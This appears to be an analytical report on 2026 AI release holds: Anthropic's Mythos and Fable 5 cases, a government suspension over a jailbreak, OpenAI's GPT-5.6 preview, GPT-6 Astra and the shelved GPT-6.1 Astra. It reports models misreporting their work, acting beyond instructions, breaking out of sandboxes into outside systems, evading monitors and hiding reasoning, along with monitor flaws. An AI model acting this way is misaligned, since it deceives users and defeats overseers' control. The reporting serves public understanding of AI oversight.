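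The figures for repairs are less complete. Mozilla reported how many flaws it fixed, but the total of 10,000 covers flaws that the partners found, whether or not they were fixed. As indirect evidence that patching had sped up, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic did not publish a total for repairs by partners, partly because describing flaws that users had not yet patched would have put those users at risk.

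The update covers every stage from discovery to repair for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. These are its figures for high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, almost always by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
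| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows do not form a perfect sequence, because Anthropic reported some flaws unchecked at maintainers' request, but the drop is so steep that this hardly matters. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model flagged. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 1,596 flaws had been disclosed to maintainers and 97 (6%) had been fixed.

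Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many of the reports were recent, and it had probably missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. It also acknowledged that open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

A longer hold might therefore have helped more than a better model. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, details of a flaw can stay secret for up to 135 days after the company reports it, which gives maintainers time to write a patch and users time to install it. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that period would end on 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 came out. The organisations most exposed to attack are also the last to benefit. A hospital with old software, for example, gains nothing from a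 discovery until its supplier has written a patch and the hospital has installed it.

Some of the repair work used a public model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. Withholding Mythos Preview was useful mainly because it kept the strongest tool from attackers during this work, so the value of withholding it depends on how soon attackers could get something comparable elsewhere.

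### GPT-5.5 and the length of the head start

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested in April completed the same attack in 6 of 10.

Ten runs per model are too few to tell the two apart reliably. If they were equally able, a gap in scores at least this wide would arise by chance in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). Other evidence favours Mythos Preview. In its May update, Anthropic cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and two new academic tests of exploit writing ranked it highest.

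How dangerous GPT-5.5 was in public hands depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as the model's abilities, and the number of completed runs does not measure how hard those safeguards were for an ordinary customer to evade. If they were easy to evade, even a partner that had the Preview from the first day of internal use would have been only 58 days ahead of the public, and most partners had much less time. If the safeguards held, the partners' head start lasted until someone released a comparable model without effective protections.

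Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. But according to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, already nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Because GLM-5.3's safeguards can be removed, it marks the end of the head start more firmly than the release of GPT-5.5 does. By that measure, the first partners had about six months from the announcement. That was long enough for Anthropic to complete its disclosure process for the earliest reports, but not necessarily for every user to install the patches.

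### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power

Some observers doubted from the start that safety was the real reason for the hold. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked in April whether "most dangerous" had come to mean "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was covering for a lack of computing power. It also asked who gains when a handful of companies that already dominate the industry get the best models first. Tech Trenches later pointed out that Anthropic's warnings during 2026 had repeatedly come close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but conceded that it could not prove anybody had timed them. Anthropic also launches products so often that such coincidences are easy to find.

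The restriction brought Anthropic publicity, but outsiders confirmed enough of its claims to rule out a pure marketing exercise. AISI tested the model independently, Mozilla repaired hundreds of real flaws, and outside security firms did most of the checks on the open-source findings. *Claude Mythos*, a post by thezvi, contrasts the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld without knowing what harm the model might do. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in every major operating system and browser.

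Anthropic's first evidence had gaps. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* quotes objections from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with conventional tools that scan code for flaws and had not reported a false-positive rate for its cyber tests. The May update partly answers the second objection by reporting that about 9% of the flaws experts checked were not real, but it includes no comparison with conventional scanners.

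The argument about computing power is harder to dismiss. R&D World notes that three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw. The head of its coding product said at the time that the company had to manage its capacity. Anthropic's chat service had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an availability of 98.73%. OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, in March and said it needed the chips for other work.

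Partners were to pay two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as the public later paid for Fable 5, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens according to *Behold Mythos!*. If the difference reflects running costs, offering the Preview to millions of users would have been expensive, and Anthropic had a practical reason to wait for a cheaper model.

In its announcements between April and June, Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and the lack of adequate safeguards as its reasons for withholding the model. It came closest to answering its critics in October, when Amodei maintained in a post that a general release would have been the better business decision. He did not say whether the company had enough chips for one.

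The terms of the preview are better evidence than his assurance. A company that merely lacked capacity could have charged a high price and let customers use the model for any purpose. Anthropic instead limited partners to cybersecurity work and promised them up to $100 million of free use, which took up computing power it could have sold. A chip shortage may have made the decision easier, but it does not explain those terms.

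## GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5: releases held or reversed by the US government

In the holds described so far, the developer decided when to release its model, but in June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. A government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at officials' request. The government's written policy on such reviews, an executive order of 2 June, described them as voluntary.

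### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already arranging to test more models before release. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements allowing this, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump then planned an executive order, largely because of what Mythos Preview could do, but withdrew a draft on 21 May. The length of the review was one of his concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

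The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. According to BGR, the other notable difference is that the signed order adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

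David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer". Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his argument that developers can now comply without delaying a release, because the government can do its review while they make their other preparations. He said the lawyers who draft such orders had told him the period is counted in calendar days. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's maximum is about the same as the minimum in the EU's code of practice.

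Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before a limited preview, which itself comes before general release. News reports often describe the 30 days as the period before a model's release, which most readers would take to mean its general release. The order sets no length for the preview, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also does not explain how to count the days if a developer skips the preview and releases a model straight to the public.

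This weakens Sacks's argument somewhat. The review may add no time if the government tests a model while the developer is still testing it, though officials may then be examining an early checkpoint. Once the developer is ready to start its preview, every further day of government access delays it. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

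The review applies only to what the order calls a "covered frontier model". Federal agencies had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking skills and set a threshold on them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models cross it. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. The definition does not cover help with biological weapons, although developers' own safety frameworks usually treat it as a main risk. Sacks wrote that the framework would apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Outsiders cannot check this because the benchmarks and threshold are secret.

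The order does not specify what officials should do if they find a dangerous capability, and it gives them no power to extend the 30 days. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. That limit applies only to powers derived from this section, and another clause preserves every power that a department already has by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers.

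### Fable 5, switched off after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

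The legal basis was export control. A company may need a government licence to send certain technology abroad, and giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The government's later letter lifting the restrictions, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers both kinds of export. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment as well as public release. During earlier holds, the developer's staff had continued to use the model.

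In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. It advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could probably have kept its American customers, so a similar future order might cut off only users from other countries.

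#### The dispute over the jailbreak

The letter did not specify the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

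Anthropic says the technique had reached only the outer edge of its protections. Its misuse classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful or that could serve either attack or defence. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets into the margin gives the user help with routine defensive work. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, and as of 30 June nobody had found one for Fable 5.

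If this is right, the suspension kept nothing from attackers that they could not already get from a public model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but the claim is specific and Amazon helped review the evidence, so others could easily have spotted an error. The government's side is harder to assess because its letter gave no technical reasons. Officials may not have known on 12 June how narrow the bypass was. If it had been the first sign of a universal jailbreak, acting at once would have been sensible. That would justify a suspension of a few days while experts checked, but it does less to explain one of 18 days.

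Anthropic also objected to the precedent of withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

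In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft of such a law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let only the Commerce Department halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, which Anthropic described as minor and already known, would be unlikely to meet that standard.

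### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models, since these were vetted American users. It fits less well with the reported trigger, because Mythos 5 had never depended on the safeguards that the Amazon researchers bypassed.

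The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI, the US testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

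If CAISI did consider the original safeguards strong, its tests do not explain why the models had to be off the market for 18 days. The new classifier had closed one loophole that Anthropic regarded as harmless. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The outcome looks at least as much like a negotiated settlement as a response to test results, and Bove (2026) calls it a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

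Anthropic published a list of its commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- Before a broad release, government testers get early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff work beside them.
- The company promptly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and gives them its new safeguards to test.
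- It sets aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It works with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about a score, though a low score would not have prevented the government from intervening.

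### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The series consists of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the limited preview had around 20 partners.

Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. But according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026), officials approved access customer by customer, which would mean the government could veto individual customers. Altman reportedly described the same arrangement to OpenAI's staff. TechSpot, citing The Information, reports that the request followed concerns at two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director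 and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

OpenAI agreed but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, and said it would work with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. General release followed on 9 July.

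Sol's hacking skills help explain the official concern. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not build a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework.

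#### What OpenAI tested before and during the preview

Much of the work on safeguards came before the preview. OpenAI ran automated attacks to look for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about a month on 1,000 of them. Outside experts also attacked the model by hand, and OpenAI planned for them to continue during the preview.

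OpenAI used the preview partly to test how often its safeguards blocked or delayed legitimate work. When a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation and determines whether to withhold the answer. The preview's roughly 20 organisations could provide plenty of evidence about disruption to legitimate work, particularly in security, where attack and defence look alike, but less about misuse, because officials and OpenAI had admitted only customers they trusted.

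The government seems to have had a different purpose for the delay. TechSpot reports that the administration expected a staggered release to help US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model. Identifying threats could mean testing the model, preparing defences or both. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify a result that would end the preview, so the general release on 9 July cannot be matched to any published finding.

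The table compares the two holds on the same five facts.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | none announced | "coming weeks" |
| Actual length | 18 days of export controls, and one more before users regained access | 13 days from preview to general release |
| Who could end it | the US government | OpenAI in law, though it was acting on a government request |
| What ended it | a new classifier, government tests and promises by Anthropic | no test result that OpenAI had set in advance |
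| What reached outsiders | three days of public access beforehand, and Mythos 5 for some US organisations from 26 June | access for about 20 organisations |

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Formally, OpenAI was free to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The executive order barred the use of its provisions to create a mandatory clearance, and the voluntary framework it called for did not exist yet. But Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks by then. The Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours, with a letter that gave no technical reasons. A company in OpenAI's position could expect a recall to harm it more than a short delay before launch, since a recall would disrupt customers who already relied on the model.

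Several lawyers had doubted early on that the order's reviews would be voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form", and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that taking part might become almost compulsory, because developers that declined could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

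Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over early customers against companies in conflict with the administration. He made the comment to The Register, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the Fable 5 order, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a request would have had reason to consider the possibility.

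There is also evidence that OpenAI was not simply giving in to the request. It wrote that benchmarks could not capture every way Sol might be used, and it cited this uncertainty and the model's greater capabilities as reasons for a phased release. None of the accounts of the request mentions a threat. Government testers had also examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so Anthropic had not lost the model for refusing a review.

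Anthropic's experience, however, suggested that cooperating before a release did not protect a developer afterwards. Letting officials approve the customers probably offered OpenAI more protection, because officials would find it harder to object to a release they had helped arrange. OpenAI's agreement was legally voluntary, but the company had to decide without knowing the consequences of refusing.

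### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which made it due on 1 August. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary. On 3 August, an official said the administration had completed the framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, but the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

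Officials went through the document with companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. *Scoop* also reports that the final text has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

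People briefed on the meetings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. They said it excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

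Because of the exemption, the government asks developers to delay the models it could most easily recall, but does not review models that nobody can recall. The reason may be partly practical. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which matters little to Chinese developers of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller American developers were concerned that a few large companies were shaping the rules in private, and that customers might come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

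The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. One open question was whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments. The executive order places the US government's 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", so a body such as the UK's AISI would have to wait if it counts as one. This might explain why Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 for partners in September without giving it to AISI first, but nobody has shown that the framework was the reason.

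Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether a later model went through the review, how many of the 30 days the government used or what it found, unless the developer or an official discloses this. The government does not publish a list of models that the NSA has designated, and outsiders cannot compare a model's scores with a classified threshold. According to Tam, in *United States*, federal review of models was still largely voluntary in late November, and the bills in Congress that would require evaluations before deployment had not become law.

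## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, one shelved

OpenAI made two more release decisions in August and September 2026, both on its own as far as is publicly known. GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than any earlier OpenAI model, and the company released it after about four weeks of extra work. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done and went beyond its instructions, and OpenAI cancelled its release shortly before the planned date.

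### What OpenAI tested and changed in August

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High" in its safety framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and encrypted weights.

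By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold, and it described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing that OpenAI had also used for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test uses known flaws, which a model may have seen in training, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and during that test it found and used two unreported flaws.

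In tests led by experts, Astra also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, which Sol had not managed in its own browser tests. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On a well-protected operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These examples cover one browser and one operating system, but the first condition requires many systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen to apply the stricter rules before it had complete proof.

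The new safeguards had to address the risk that criminals would use Astra and the risk that Astra would break into systems by itself while pursuing a task. To reduce criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This result would not justify a release by itself, because an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through. OpenAI also relies on misuse classifiers and has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

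To test for the second risk, OpenAI put decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks, modelled on the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test, and also gives zero for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

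A clean score is weaker evidence for Astra than it would be for a model whose reasoning is easier to check. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing.

### The pauses in training and research

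After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused several kinds of work, each for a different length of time. It described most of these pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The last row of the table is about a separate incident in September.

| What OpenAI stopped | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | immediately after the July break-in | different dates for different runs |
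| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | after the break-in, no exact date given | two weeks later |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | whenever each piece of work met them, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | before 18 August | 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September | 1 October |

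The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, and the security requirements slowed other work on it. The hold on the largest run did not directly delay GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had planned that run for later versions. OpenAI restarted the run six days before GPT-6 Astra came out but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It is unclear whether the run contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development because of safety concerns. It could continue its research during earlier holds, but this time the research suffered too. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the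 work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The hold on GPT-6 Astra lasted 27 days, counting from 7 August until the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI had told Axios in August that it was slowing the release, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It had published no launch date, so it is unknown how much later than planned the release came.

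### Why a Critical rating did not block the release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The condition for release is the same at Critical, the higher threshold, but OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while it develops the model, even if it never plans to release it. That is why the announcement of 7 August led straight to a pause in internal work.

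OpenAI uses its own judgement to decide what counts as sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, is made up of company leaders.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended on giving its general abilities and its strongest hacking abilities to different people. At first, only a small group of testers got the hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic had divided access in a similar way with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

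OpenAI also gave customers a version of the monitoring it uses on its own agents. Whenever Astra uses tools, automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. Axios reported that these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. In effect, OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes interrupt its users in order to release Astra sooner.

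On 7 August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations, and the UK's AISI tested Astra before its public release. OpenAI did not say whether any of this testing would fall under the White House's voluntary framework. On 3 September the company gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra. Paying ChatGPT users were to get access over the following days.

### The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

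On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Journal's article, says the model had been days or weeks from release, with a debut planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing demanding tasks without human help.

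Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The press accounts include no scores, so it is hard to tell how far short it fell.

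Jain said that users call a model lazy if it gives up at the first obstacle, but that one that keeps looking for a way round may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks could plausibly cause both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, since the model may then earn the reward by taking a forbidden route or falsely claiming success.

OpenAI's standard for release may have depended partly on how earlier models behaved. The company had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI expects each flagship to behave at least as well as the last, GPT-6 Astra's unusually good results made the standard harder for GPT-6.1 Astra to meet.

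OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical hacking skills, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions. The hacking risk was easier to contain because OpenAI could limit the strongest hacking functions to chosen users and block harmful requests from everyone else. Vetting customers does not help with a model that misreports its work, because it can mislead any customer during an ordinary task. Monitors can stop some unauthorised actions, but OpenAI had written in *Path to Astra* that they cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

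### What made the second hold easier

OpenAI gave up much less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Without GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best product would have been GPT-5.6 Sol. By late September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale and could remain the flagship while OpenAI worked on a successor.

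OpenAI also had cheaper models to sell. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. That autumn it sold GPT-6.1 Sol for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, which sits between Luna and Sol in OpenAI's range, followed in late October.

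A smaller model can be a close substitute for a larger one for some work. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that in OpenAI's November tests, the next version of Sol scored within half a point of the next Astra on a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost.

The shared version number does not mean that the other 6.1 models had the same faults. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that models with the same number may have similar training data or personality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

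Recent incidents would have made a release hard to defend. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts. In the week before the decision, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its top models on tasks with external tools. If it had then released a model that used such tools without permission and harmed customers, OpenAI could not have claimed to be unaware of the risk. Earlier in September, Altman had endorsed a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the development of new models.

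OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. The timing made the decision more awkward because the company had to appear without its planned flagship. But developers would have asked about the model anyway, and by announcing the decision first, OpenAI could present the model's absence as evidence of high standards.

Commercial interest probably favoured the hold too. Businesses buy a model like Astra to work unsupervised, which it cannot do if they have to check whether its reports are true. OpenAI had written in *Pacing our model development* in August that models people can trust are essential to better products. The decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers found excellent but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

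Shelving the model still had a commercial downside, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers and the model was better at the long, unsupervised tasks those customers want. The Free Press Journal describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

### October and November

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during a pause that began on 20 September, after a research model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It could not retrain GPT-6.1 Astra to correct its faults during the pause, which may help explain why it cancelled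 the release instead of postponing it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. It had kept a few internet connections after July for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, cut off internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the three weeks in between, the public had reason to think training was still suspended.

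The Straits Times also reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, disclosed several weaknesses in the internal monitoring system OpenAI had relied on when it released Astra. The two groups had found them in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

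OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. If the cancelled model would otherwise have come out in October, OpenAI went without an improved flagship for 17 to 47 days. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model.

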